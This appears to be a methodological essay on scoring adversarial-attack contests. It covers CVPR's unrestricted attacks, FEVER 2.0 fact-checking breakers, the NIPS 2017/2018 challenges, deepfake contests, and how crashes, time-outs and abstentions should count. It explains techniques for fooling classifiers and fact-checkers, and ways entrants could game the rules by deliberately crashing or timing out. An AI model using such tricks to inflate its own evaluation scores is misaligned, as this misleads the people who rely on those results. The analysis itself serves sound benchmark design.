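Chen and colleagues chose 15,000 photographs that the target classifiers labelled correctly before any attack, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. The targets in the first stage were EfficientNet-B5, ResNeXt101 and Inception-V4. For the second stage, which lasted seven days, the organisers switched to three larger networks, EfficientNet-L2, ViT-Large and ResNeSt269. They scored both stages automatically:

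automatic score = 100 × hit rate × √(1 − FID / 200) × √(1 − 2 × (LPIPS − 0.2))

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much the altered images as a group differ statistically from the originals. The organisers capped it at 200 and kept LPIPS between 0.2 and 0.7, so either measure could reduce the score to zero. They included LPIPS mainly to stop teams submitting unrelated pictures found online.

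The ten best teams went through to the final, along with ten that experts picked from lower in the ranking. The finalists handed over their programs, and the organisers ran these on the last 5,000 photographs, which they had kept private. Five annotators then compared each successful altered image with its original. They voted on whether the meaning had stayed the same and graded the quality from 1 to 5. The final score was:

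final score(*a*) = Σ [ hit on image *k* ] × meaning preserved (0 or 1) × average quality grade / 5

Suppose three of the five annotators say that an altered image of a teapot still shows a teapot, and the grades are 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The average is 3.2, so the image scores 0.64 points. If one of those three had voted the other way, it would have scored zero.

The table shows the top five teams. The hit rates and average grades for the last stage come partly from the teams' own reports and partly from calculations from their scores. The average grade counts a hit as zero if its meaning changed.

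| Team | Hit rate, stage 1 | Hit rate, stage 2 | Automatic score, stage 2 | Hit rate, final | Average grade per hit | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.8% | 74.9 | about 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 76.0% | 57.3 | at least about 90% | at most about 2.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 76.6% | 63.3 | not given | not given | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.1% | 80.0% | 66.3 | 95.5% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
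| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 80.0% | 56.4 | 78.4% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

AdvRandom won first place because of its human grades. On hits alone, it would have finished behind the three other teams whose final hit rates are known or can be estimated. Its program tried L∞ limits from 4 to 64 on each image and stopped at the first that fooled a separate group of surrogates. Advers allowed changes of up to 32 on every image, which fooled the target more often but earned much lower grades.

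GoodAdv had the lowest hit rate of the five in both early stages and still finished second. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the good visual quality of its images, but the final figures don't fit that explanation well. GoodAdv's average grade was well below the winner's, so it can only have reached 2,114 points by fooling the target far more often than it had in the early stages.

Even the winner's average was slightly below 3, the grade for images that look "so so". The totals don't show whether the winner's images were mediocre or whether some good ones scored zero because their meaning had changed.

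The automatic stages also limited what the annotators saw. The contest was meant to explore large, visible changes, but at least three of the top five teams worked within an L∞ limit. Advers tried several kinds of attack and chose an L∞-limited one because it got a higher automatic score.

### FEVER 2.0 and potency

Each of the eight fact-checking programs in FEVER 2.0 had to label a claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and to back either of the first two labels with sentences from Wikipedia. A program's FEVER score is the share of claims for which it gets both the label and any required evidence right. An attacker could therefore earn credit when a program gave the correct label but the wrong evidence. On nine paraphrased claims by the team TMLab, the programs chose the correct label 43% of the time but never found the correct evidence.

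The attackers, called breakers, could each submit up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. While preparing a submission, breakers could test 50 claims twice a day and see every program's FEVER score. The organisers released half of each submission to teams that wanted to repair their programs and kept the other half for the test. The organisers also checked by hand that each claim was grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines.

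Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, define a breaker's score, called potency, as:

potency(*a*) = correct rate(*a*) × the mean over all programs *s* of [ 1 − FEVER score of *s* on *a*'s claims ]

The correct rate is the share of claims that passed the check. Under the plan Thorne and Vlachos had published, the programs' errors would count only on accepted claims. Potency would then be an ordinary mean score in which rejected claims earn zero, much like the CVPR formula without the quality grade.

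Here are two invented breakers under that plan:

| Breaker | Claims submitted | Claims accepted | Average error on accepted claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 95% | 38% |
| B | 500 | 450 | 60% | 54% |

Without the correction, A would win because of eight claims. It should lose, because its other twelve can't be used to judge the programs. They may have the wrong label or be too garbled to have a right one. If breakers can test claims in advance, the scoring also needs to penalize bad ones, since a mislabelled claim looks like an excellent attack. A better program is more likely to answer it correctly and be marked wrong.

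The next table gives the official results. Its test sizes and most of its average errors come from *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020). TMLab's average error comes from its own paper, *TMLab* (Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka, 2019), because the slightly higher figure in *DeSePtion* doesn't reproduce the official potency.

| Breaker | Claims in the test | Average error | Correct rate | Potency |
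|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 79 | 78.80% | 84.81% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP | 501 | 68.51% | 81.44% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 102 | 79.66% | 64.71% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' baseline | 498 | 60.34% | 82.33% | 49.68% |

NbAuzDrLqg had the highest average error but came third because more than a third of its claims failed the check. A fourth team, Papelo, would have come second with a potency of 64.79%, but it didn't qualify because all its claims were of the "not enough information" type. A program that always gave that answer would have been right about every valid claim Papelo submitted.

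The published error rates seem to count rejected claims, although the plan was to exclude them. TMLab's 78.80% is 498 errors out of 632, the total for 79 claims and eight programs. Its 67 accepted claims alone would give a total of 536, and no whole number of errors out of 536 gives 78.80%. NbAuzDrLqg's figure also fits only if all its claims are counted. Under the planned formula, its potency could have been from 44% to 65%, depending on how many of the errors were on rejected claims.

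The correction can change a ranking much more than it did here. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues compared five automatic attacks with unmodified claims. A paraphrasing program caused the highest error rate, 65.6%, but only 34% of its claims were correct, so its potency was 22.3%, the lowest of all. The unmodified claims scored 43.5%, and the best attack, which used hand-written rules, scored 56.5%.

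All these figures describe programs from 2018 and 2019. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) found that most studies of attacks on claims still used the FEVER data. However, *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) reports that existing attacks of this kind work poorly against fact-checkers that combine a large language model with web search.

### Small sets of claims

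Potency depends on percentages, so a breaker does best by submitting only a few of its strongest claims. Hidey and colleagues, who competed as CUNLP, point out that their 200 or so most effective claims had a much higher potency than their rivals' smaller sets. This is true of their supported and refuted claims, where the main type caused error rates of 88% and 93%. But the contest required equal numbers of all three labels, and their "not enough information" claims of the same type caused an error rate of only 50%. A balanced set would have averaged about 77% before the correction, slightly below TMLab.

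TMLab's first place is based on 79 claims. Even if each claim fooled either all eight programs or none, the standard error of the team's potency would be about 5 points, so its 11-point lead is probably real. The 4-point gap between CUNLP and NbAuzDrLqg could easily be due to chance, especially because 38 of NbAuzDrLqg's 66 accepted claims came from a single template about the sizes of regions. Organisers could require a minimum number of claims and limit how many may come from one template.

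Small sets also distort the programs' scores. The organisers computed each program's resilience as its average FEVER score over the breakers' sets, weighting each set by its correct rate but not its size. One of TMLab's claims therefore counted more than six times as much as one of CUNLP's.

### Cost and agreement

If the twenty CVPR finalists had an average hit rate of 85%, the annotators had 85,000 pairs to judge. With five people per pair and ten seconds each, that is about 1,200 hours of work. Judging a claim usually takes longer because someone has to check it against Wikipedia, so Thorne and Vlachos capped the number of claims. In the comparison of automatic attacks, the rule-based attack produced 21,348 claims, so the researchers checked only about 100 from each attack.

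Organisers can often save money by judging a sample of images first. With 500 random images per finalist, the CVPR organisers would have estimated each team's average points per image with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. This would probably have separated AdvRandom from third place, 7 points behind, but not from GoodAdv, 2 points behind. They could then have judged the remaining images only for AdvRandom and GoodAdv.

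A larger sample doesn't help if the annotators are unreliable. If five people each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But people tend to misjudge the same difficult images, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed.

For FEVER 2.0, TMLab had two linguists independently label the claims its language model had generated, and they agreed on only 58.5%. The team's final labels were 72.6% refuted, 13.7% "not enough information", 4.3% supported and 9.4% containing language errors. Two people assigning these labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 56% of the time, only slightly less often than the linguists did. The claims were meant to be difficult, and the team presumably settled the disagreements before submitting any. Still, when two linguists disagree about a claim, a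 program marked wrong may have given a defensible answer.

Organisers should at least publish the agreement rate and drop examples on which the annotators are closely divided. They should also mix the teams' entries before giving them to annotators, so that one strict annotator doesn't lower just one team's score.

### What the annotators should see

The CVPR annotators saw the original next to every altered image. This makes it easy to spot a substituted picture, but it also tells them what the altered image is supposed to show. A grey smear looks more like a teapot when it is next to a photograph of one. Seeing the original can also make annotators too strict about quality, because they notice colour changes that would look natural to someone who hadn't seen it. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022), the winning team's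 paper, points out that a real defender doesn't have the original to compare with.

The five quality grades made this worse by mixing similarity to the original with how easily people could identify the object. The top grade required the altered image to be basically consistent with the original, while the next required only that people could clearly identify the object. A clear picture of a car in a new colour might therefore lose a grade, even though the contest was supposed to allow such changes.

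A better check would first show annotators the altered image alone and ask what it shows, with the true label, the classifier's answer and a few others as options. The attack would count as successful only if most annotators chose the true label. If the contest also rewards faint changes, the annotators could then see the original and rate how visible the difference is.

FEVER 2.0 avoided the problem because its checkers could judge each claim against Wikipedia without knowing what the breaker had started from. But they also rejected claims for bad grammar. About 15% of TMLab's claims failed the check, mostly because of repeated words or wrong verb forms. Such mistakes often leave the meaning clear, and someone spreading false claims online has little reason to avoid them. A contest about real misinformation should reject a claim only if its label is wrong or readers can't tell what it means.

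## Crashes, time-outs and missing outputs

Attacks and classifiers sometimes crash or run out of time before they return anything. This is usually an accident rather than a deliberate refusal to answer, and organisers need a rule for it.

### When an attack returns no image

In 2017, an attack earned nothing for an image it failed to deliver, because Kurakin and colleagues' scoring formula treated a missing image as one that every defence labelled correctly. If a program had not finished a batch of 100 images after 500 seconds, the software interrupted it and moved on to the next batch.

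Losing one batch would have dropped TSAIL's winning untargeted attack to fourth place, because each batch held 2% of the images and contributed about 8,200 of its 410,363 hits. The rules withheld points only for images that an attack had not produced. A program that stopped partway through a batch should therefore have kept its points for the images it had already saved, but one that waited to save all 100 at the end would have lost the points for the whole batch.

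Teams could protect themselves against crashes and time-outs by first saving a copy of every original photograph, then replacing the copies one by one with altered versions. In the untargeted track, unaltered copies earned a few points, so an attack that changed nothing could slightly outscore one that crashed. Organisers could remove this oddity by substituting the original for any missing image.

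A perfect distance score in 2018 was zero, so Brendel and colleagues recorded each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image. The rules for entrants on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* mention only a "worst-case adversarial" and don't specify that it is a grey image.

The size of this penalty depends on the photograph. A 64 by 64 image has 12,288 values. If they average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the distance to mid-grey is 0.25 × √12,288, or 27.7. That is about 17 times the best score on the untargeted leaderboard. A foggy scene with a standard deviation of 0.05 is 5.5 away from mid-grey, so the penalty is a fifth as large.

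The grey image is also not the worst case, because an unrelated photograph with the same average and spread as the original would typically be about 39 away, compared with 27.7 for the grey image. The team JeromeR, which came third in the targeted track, returned a training photograph of the target class whenever its attack failed. If the classifier recognised that photograph, the attack succeeded, but often at a greater distance than the organisers would have recorded for a failure. Blending the photograph into the original until the label changed, as one of the organisers' baseline attacks did, would have been at least as good. Organisers can ensure that a success never scores worse than a failure by capping every distance at the value for the grey image.

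### How a median treats failures

An attack's score in 2018 was the median distance over all images and the five leading defences, and a median is very forgiving of failures. Suppose an attack succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and every failure has a larger distance than every success. If the organisers sort all the distances from smallest to largest, the successes fill the first part of the list and the failures fill the rest. The median is halfway along the whole list. As long as *p* is at least one half, that point falls among the successes, and the share of successes up to that point is 0.5 / *p*:

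attack score = the 0.5 / *p* quantile of the successful distances, if *p* ≥ 0.5

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the numbers lies. If an attack always fails on one of the five defences, *p* is 0.8 and 0.5 / 0.8 is 0.625, so its score is the 62.5th percentile of its successful distances. An attack that never fails gets the 50th percentile.

The next table assumes that successful distances are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and that each failure counts as 28.

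| Defences on which the attack always fails | Success rate | Percentile of successful distances | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50th | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One | 80% | 62.5th | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Two | 60% | 83.3rd | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Three | 40% | none | 28 | 17.6 |

The median changes little until more than half the attempts fail, then jumps to the penalty. The mean rises steadily as failures increase, but depends heavily on the penalty the organisers choose.

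Failing can even leave the score unchanged. The table's figures are for five equally hard defences. If one defence is so hard that the attack would need an above-median distance on every image, replacing those distances with the penalty does not change the median. Brendel and colleagues tested attacks on the top five defences partly to make attackers concentrate on the hardest ones, but under a pooled median a team could ignore the hardest of the five and work on the others.

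A crashed attack had less effect on the defences' scores. For each image, the organisers used the smallest distance that any of the top five attacks achieved, so if one attack crashed, the other four still counted. A defence received the large substitute distance only when all five attacks failed.

### Missing images in the deepfake contests

In AADD-2026, teams had to submit each original deepfake together with its altered version, and the organisers at the University of Catania evaluated only complete pairs. The final score appears to be a total over all the images, so a missing pair would earn nothing. An average over the submitted pairs would have let a team raise its score by submitting only its few best images.

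Requiring teams to submit the originals adds an avoidable risk. A team that leaves one out or misnames it may lose credit for a successful attack, even though the organisers already have the file. The organisers did supply a script showing the required structure and format, which mattered because only the last version each team sent before the deadline counted.

In the image track of ImageCLEF's *Deepfake Detection and Generation Task*, missing images lowered the quality score. Kim and colleagues, who ran the official scoring code, report that an image gets a similarity of −1, the lowest possible value, if the code can't read it or the face-recognition program finds no face in it. A missing image, an undetected face or a mismatched set of facial landmarks gets a landmark distance of 0.5. The code averages each measure over all 1,002 images, and the organisers convert the averages to scores.

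For an accurate team, these penalties are out of proportion to the number of missing images. Go-To-Germany had a quality score of 0.619, based on an average similarity of 0.5366 and an average landmark distance of 0.0065. If one typical image (0.1% of the total) had been missing, the score would have fallen by about 1%, to 0.612. If ten had been missing, it would have fallen by about 10%, to 0.558.

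This happens partly because −1 is so far below 0.4, the point at which similarity starts to earn credit. The landmark formula adds to it:

landmark score = 1 − √(average distance / 0.137), or 0 if that is negative

A square root rises steeply near zero, so the first few failures lower the score the most. A team whose average distance is above 0.137 loses no more points on landmarks, however many images are missing. The organisers could have avoided both effects by scoring each image's quality separately and averaging the scores, with zero for a missing image.

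Missing or unusable images may explain the quality scores of zero for CS Morgan Lab and leehyunwoo. Their average landmark distances were 0.380 and 0.258. If their other images were accurate, about three quarters of the first entry's images and half of the second's must have received the 0.5 penalty. If those images also received a similarity of −1, both average similarities would be negative. The organisers may have published these as zero. But badly placed landmarks could also have caused the large distances.

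MarsadLab's zero for evading participants' detectors needs a different explanation. The team's average landmark distance was 0.0093, and every missing image adds 0.5 to the total distance, so at most 18 of its 1,002 images can have been missing. If missing data caused the zero, the problem was probably in the detectors' outputs or in how the organisers matched them to the images.

This zero may have lowered MarsadLab's rank by several places. The other ten entries evaded participants' detectors 52% to 89% as often as they evaded the organisers' detectors. If MarsadLab's ratio fell in the same range, its overall score would be between 0.21 and 0.30, which would place it between third and sixth instead of ninth. When organisers don't have a result, they should leave the cell blank and explain how they ranked the entry without it.

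### When a classifier returns no label

In 2017, a defence earned no point for an image it failed to label. If it failed on even one image, the organisers also removed it entirely from the scoring of attacks. They wanted attackers to be "neither rewarded nor penalized" for making a defence crash or time out, because the competition was only about classification accuracy.

Without this second rule, each missing label would have counted as a hit for an untargeted attack, because Kurakin and colleagues represent a missing label as one that never equals the true label. A targeted attack would have gained nothing, since a missing label isn't the chosen label either.

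The 2018 organisers counted an attack as successful if the classifier failed to label a legitimate input, for instance because it produced an error. "Legitimate" presumably ruled out malformed files, such as images of the wrong size. Since the score was a distance, a tiny change that crashed a classifier scored as well as an equally small change that fooled it. If a classifier crashed on the unaltered photograph, the attacker got a distance of zero.

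Whether a crash should count depends on what the attacker wants. In their proposal for the contest, Brendel and colleagues illustrate untargeted attacks with a system that doesn't recognise a stop sign, and targeted attacks with one that reads a $10 cheque as a $1,000,000 cheque. Crashing the recognition program may suit the first attacker just as well, but it doesn't help a forger who needs the cheque read as a larger amount. The 2018 rule should have made an exception for targeted attacks.

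Organisers have at least five options, and each gives somebody a different incentive:

| Treatment of a missing label | Attack that caused it | Other attacks | Classifier's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as a success for the attack (2018) | Gains | No change | Falls |
| Removes the classifier from attack scoring (2017) | May gain or lose | May gain or lose | Falls slightly |
| Removes only that image, for that attack and classifier | Gains if it would have failed | No change | Rises if the answer would have been wrong |
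| Counts as a correct answer | Loses any hit it would have had | No change | Rises if the answer would have been wrong |
| Earns neither side a point | Loses any hit it would have had | No change | Falls if the answer would have been right |

Attackers and defenders can both exploit a rule that removes only the affected image from scoring. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 60 of 100 images. If it crashes the classifier on 20 of the 40 images where it would have failed, its hit rate rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80). Similarly, a classifier that labels 70 of 100 images correctly can raise its accuracy from 70% to 87.5% by timing out on 20 of the 30 that it would have got wrong.

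The organisers could instead remove the image for every attack on that classifier, so that all attacks are scored on the same images. An attacker could still manipulate the ranking by causing crashes. Suppose attack A has 60 hits out of 100 and attack B has 65. If A crashes the classifier on ten images where A would have failed and B succeeds, A then has 60 hits out of 90 and B has 55, so A ranks above B.

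### How removing a classifier can change the winner

The 2017 rule was meant to be neutral, but removing a classifier helps some attacks and hurts others. Consider two attacks with these hit rates on three classifiers:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Mean of all three | Mean without classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Attack B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

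B wins if all three classifiers count, but A wins if a single image crashes classifier 3. That image could come from any attack in the contest, even the worst one, whose team has no stake in who comes first.

Removing a classifier helps A against B if A's lead on that classifier is smaller than its average lead over all of them, counting a deficit as a negative lead. Here A is behind by 0.5 on classifier 3 but only by 0.1 on average, so it benefits from the removal. An entrant therefore gains most from crashing the classifiers on which its attack scores badly and its rivals' attacks score well.

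Such a removal could have affected first place in 2017. TSAIL beat Sangxia Huang by 2,514 hits across the defences that counted, but at least two seem not to have counted. With those two included, Huang would have won if his attack had outperformed TSAIL's by just over 25 percentage points on each. That would have been a large difference, but his worst-case score was 20 points higher than TSAIL's, so the two attacks had different weaknesses.

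Attackers would have found it hard to crash a defence deliberately in that contest, because clipping kept every picture the defences received close to the original. An attacker would have needed a defence whose running time depended heavily on the picture, such as one that kept smoothing an image until it stopped changing.

The owner of a defence could have removed it far more easily, by programming it to return no label for one image. The defence would have lost at most one point out of 725,000, and the organisers would have removed it as a target for every attack. Several teams entered both attacks and defences, and such a team would have benefited if its own attack did unusually badly against its defence. Nothing in the results suggests that anyone tried this, but a rule shouldn't let an entrant choose whether its defence counts while giving up almost no points.

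### How many entries dropped out in 2017

Kurakin and colleagues don't say how many programs they excluded. Dividing the raw scores by the normalised ones implies that the final scoring included 105 defences and 145 attacks. For example, TSAIL's defence had 691,044 points and a normalised score of 0.953164, which gives a maximum of 725,000 points, or 5,000 images times 145 attacks. Teams had submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks, so at least two defences and eleven attacks seem to be missing from the final scoring.

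The true numbers may be higher because the organisers' own baselines appear in the rankings. For example, if three of the 105 defences were baselines not counted among the 107 submissions, five submitted defences must have dropped out.

Attacks were much more likely to drop out than defences, although each attack had to process only 50 batches and each defence up to 7,800 (50 from each of 156 attacks). If random machine faults had caused the attacks' failures, the fault rate would have been about 0.15% per batch. At that rate, an average defence would have failed on about eleven batches, and almost every defence would have dropped out. Most of the failed attacks therefore probably had bugs or were too slow, unless the organisers reran batches on which defences failed.

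The missing attacks are unlikely to have affected first place among the defences. TSAIL's defence led by 21,489 correct labels, so iyswim, in second place, would have needed to do 39 percentage points better on average against eleven further attacks to catch up. The order lower down is less certain, because Anil Thomas, in third place, was only 2,087 labels ahead of erko. Erko would have taken third place by doing 3.8 points better on average against the same eleven attacks.

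Leaving out attacks can also inflate a defence's worst-case score, which is its lowest accuracy against any attack that counts. The best worst-case score among the defences was 53.6%. An attack excluded for failing to deliver even one image might have lowered it.

The organisers could have scored the defences on the images that incomplete attacks did produce, instead of excluding those attacks altogether. An attack that missed one batch would still have supplied 4,900 images. Every defence received the same stored images, so a missing image was missing for all of them, and no defence could have caused the gap because the attacks had finished before the defences ran.

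### Time limits

A limit of 500 seconds for 100 images allows five seconds per image, and most of the leading attacks in 2017 used nearly all of that time. The table gives the median time per batch for the five best attacks and the best baseline in each track.

| Rank | Untargeted attack | Seconds | Targeted attack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 423 | TSAIL | 392 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 421 | Sangxia | 414 |
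| 3 | Stanford & Suns | 497 | FatFingers | 493 |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76 | Anil Thomas | 495 |
| 5 | toshi_k | 448 | WNP | 487 |
| Baseline | One-step method | 17 | Iterative method | 127 |

The team iwiwi needed 76 seconds and came within 1.3 percentage points of first place in the untargeted track. Under a 100-second limit, it could have submitted the same program, but the other four teams would have had to reduce their running times. The time limit can therefore affect the ranking, much as the limit on pixel changes can.

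The attack by Stanford & Suns took a median of 497 seconds per batch. The program probably checked the clock and stopped just in time. A program that runs a fixed number of steps is more likely to time out when it gets close to the limit. On a machine 12% slower, a batch that normally takes 448 seconds, like toshi_k's, would take 502, which is over the limit.

Extra computing time is worthwhile only if it improves the images enough to offset the risk of losing batches. Extra steps that raise an attack's hit rate from 77% to 78% help the team only if they cause it to lose fewer than about one batch in 78. With 50 batches, losing even one would lower the score by more than the extra steps raised it.

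The organisers could have given attacks more time without adding much to the total running time. If every attack had used its full 500 seconds on every batch, all 156 would have taken about 11 hours on the 100 virtual machines. If all 107 defences had done the same, they would have taken about 48 days. Doubling the limit for attacks alone would therefore have added at most 11 hours.

Queries complicate time limits because each program has to wait for the other. In 2018, a classifier had 40 milliseconds per image, and an attack had 900 seconds per batch of ten. Neither limit included set-up, which could take another 100 seconds. An attack that used all its queries sent 10,000 images per batch. A classifier that took the full 40 milliseconds per image would need 400 seconds to answer them, and one that took 4 milliseconds would need 40 seconds.

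Under the rules, the 900 seconds seem to have included this waiting time. If so, slower classifiers left attacks less time for their own calculations, and a defender could have improved a classifier's score just by making it slower. Organisers can prevent this by stopping the attack's clock while the classifier runs.

The limit on classifiers also kept the contest's computing time manageable. Testing 100 attacks against 100 classifiers on 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image, would have required two billion answers. Brendel and colleagues calculate that this would have taken up to 925 days on one graphics processor, at 40 milliseconds per answer. Their knockout rounds reduced the maximum to 82 days.

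### Tests and reruns

Organisers can prevent many missing outputs by testing programs before the contest. The 2018 organisers gave teams a tool for checking their code and its running time, and they planned to simulate the whole competition with invented participants. The optional trial rounds in 2017 served a similar purpose.

Every classifier should also have to label a set of unaltered images before it can serve as a target. A classifier that crashes on ordinary photographs has a bug, and attackers should neither gain nor lose from it. Organisers could add harmless variations, such as random noise within the permitted limit, to find classifiers that fail on slightly unusual images. They should run these tests on the same kind of machine as the final and remove unreliable classifiers before scoring any attack, so that nobody can influence which classifiers count by crashing one during the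 contest.

Faulty machines and lost connections will still cause some failures, so organisers should automatically rerun each failed batch on another machine. If random faults affect 1% of batches, an attack with 50 batches has a 61% chance of completing all of them. Rerunning each failed batch once raises that chance to 99.5% if the faults are independent. If the rerun fails in the same way, the cause is probably the program or its input.

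Reruns also need strict rules, because an attack that makes random choices could be written to crash whenever its images do badly against a surrogate classifier, and so get another try. It could also save its progress before crashing, which would double its running time. Organisers should therefore restart the program from a clean copy, with the same time limit and the same random seed, so that it repeats the same choices.

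### Scoring denial of service separately

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable. The harm it can do depends on what the system does when its classifier fails. If a website publishes uploaded pictures when its deepfake detector doesn't respond in time, an attacker can get a picture published by crashing the detector. The attack fails if the website instead holds the picture until a person has checked it, although someone who sent thousands of such pictures could overwhelm the staff.

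A single score can't rank attacks correctly for both sites. Suppose attack A fools a detector on 70% of images and never crashes it, while attack B fools it on 60% and crashes it on another 15%. On the site that publishes unchecked pictures, B gets 75% through and A gets 70%. On the site that holds them, A still gets 70% through, but B gets only 60%.

Organisers should therefore publish the hit rate and the crash rate separately. For the main ranking, the best rule seems to be that a missing label earns neither side a point, but the classifier and the image still count in the total. Neither attackers nor defenders then gain from a crash. However, an attack loses a hit whenever it crashes a classifier it would otherwise have fooled. This should be rare if the organisers have tested the classifiers and rerun the failures, and readers can check the crash rate to see whether it is.

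## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier that abstains returns an explicit "abstain" in place of a label. Developers can plan for this answer when they build a system around the classifier, unlike a crash. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that interprets its owner's speech as a request to text someone a sensitive message. The assistant can ask if it isn't confident about the name, whereas a confident mistake sends the message to the wrong person. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) makes the same point about safety-critical uses, where declining to label an adversarial example is often less harmful than mislabeling it.

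The 2017 scoring rule gave a defence one point for a correct label and nothing for a wrong label or no answer. A defence therefore had no reason to decline, since even a random guess among ImageNet's thousand labels would be right once in a thousand tries on average.

### When a classifier should answer

Declining becomes worthwhile only if a wrong answer scores less than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the classifier has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

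*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−λ) = *p* − λ(1 − *p*)

Declining earns 0, so the classifier should answer only if this is positive, which means:

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

The table gives this threshold for three penalties, with the scores of two invented defences on 100 images.

| λ | Answer only above | Defence A: 80 right, 20 wrong | Defence B: 60 right, 5 wrong, 35 declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 60 |
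| 1 | 50% | 60 | 55 |
| 9 | 90% | −100 | 15 |

A wins when λ is below 4/3. Organisers should therefore base λ on the harm a wrong answer would do in the intended use, and announce it before anyone builds a defence.

*ATRO* (2020), a paper on training classifiers that can decline, expresses the same trade-off by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct one and *c* to declining, where *c* corresponds to 1/(1 + λ). With only two labels, a classifier gains nothing by declining if *c* is 1/2 or more, because the more likely label is right at least half the time. A penalty of λ = 1 could therefore change how a classifier handles ImageNet's thousand labels, but would have no effect on a deepfake detector that chooses between "real" and "fake".

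The threshold applies to the true chance of being right, which can be very different from a classifier's confidence score on an adversarial example. GoogLeNet was 99% confident that the altered panda was a gibbon, so it would have answered even with λ = 9.

### A contest that allowed no confident errors

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest set the maximum penalty for a wrong answer. A defence had to label each image "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single wrong label on an unambiguous image would break it. The attackers would have the defence's full code and trained network, and they could submit any picture. At least three human judges would review each picture, which would count only if they all agreed that it was definitely a bird or definitely a bicycle. The object also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large in the frame.

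Brown and colleagues planned to give half the prize pool to defenders and half to attackers. Every few weeks, a review board would choose promising defences and offer a small prize to the first team to break each one. Teams could also fund the small prize for their own defence. The first defence to last 90 days would win the large prize. Before paying it, the board would re-examine every picture that the judges had rejected, in case one was a valid attack.

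With an unlimited penalty, the threshold λ/(1 + λ) rises to 100%, and the safest defence is one that always abstains. The organisers therefore needed a minimum coverage, the share of ordinary images that a defence has to answer. They set it at 80% of a private set of unaltered pictures, but worded the requirement in three ways. In one place a defence must label 80% of the images correctly, in another it may abstain on at most 20%, and in a third it must have perfect accuracy on 80%. A defence that declined 20 images out of 100 and mislabelled ten of the rest would meet only the second version. An attacker could have quickly broken such a defence anyway by submitting an ordinary photograph that it mislabelled.

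Measuring coverage on unaltered images prevents attackers from disqualifying a defence by making it abstain. But it also lets a defence meet the requirement while refusing every picture that looks at all unusual. Brown and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, and they explicitly allowed a defence to abstain on all adversarial inputs.

The main contest was to begin once someone had clearly beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. One attack rotated and shifted the pictures, and the other two made small changes to pixel values. The results below are from Brown and colleagues' leaderboard, which gives accuracy at 80% coverage.

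| Defence | Unaltered | Rotated or shifted | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These perfect scores are much weaker evidence than 90 days without a successful attack would have been. If the organisers measured coverage separately for each attack, a defence could mislabel up to 200 of the 1,000 pictures in the L∞ test and still score 100%, provided those were the pictures it was least confident about. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Brown and colleagues had stopped both pixel attacks completely with a few lines of code that added random noise and rounded the network's output, and they gave this as an example of an uninteresting defence.

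In April 2020 the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to the copy of their project page in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. They seem never to have launched it. Brown and colleagues' published code last changed in September 2020, and the project page still describes the main contest as upcoming. There is no sign that anyone won the 90-day prize, so nobody knows whether a defence could have lasted that long or how often the judges would have agreed.

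### Partial credit for declining

A contest can also give partial credit for unanswered items without choosing a penalty. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, propose a measure called c@1 for tests in which each question has exactly one correct answer. It treats unanswered questions as if the system had got some of them right, at the rate it achieved over the whole test:

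c@1 = (1 / *n*) × (right + unanswered × right / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of questions. A system with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 unanswered out of 100 scores 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.72.

c@1 gives the 20 unanswered questions credit at 60%, the system's accuracy over all 100 questions, rather than 75%, its accuracy on the 80 it answered. If the credit were based on answered questions only, the total score would be 75%, and a system could get a perfect score by answering one question it was sure of and leaving the rest blank. Under c@1, a system with one correct answer and 99 blanks scores about 0.02, and a system that answers nothing scores zero.

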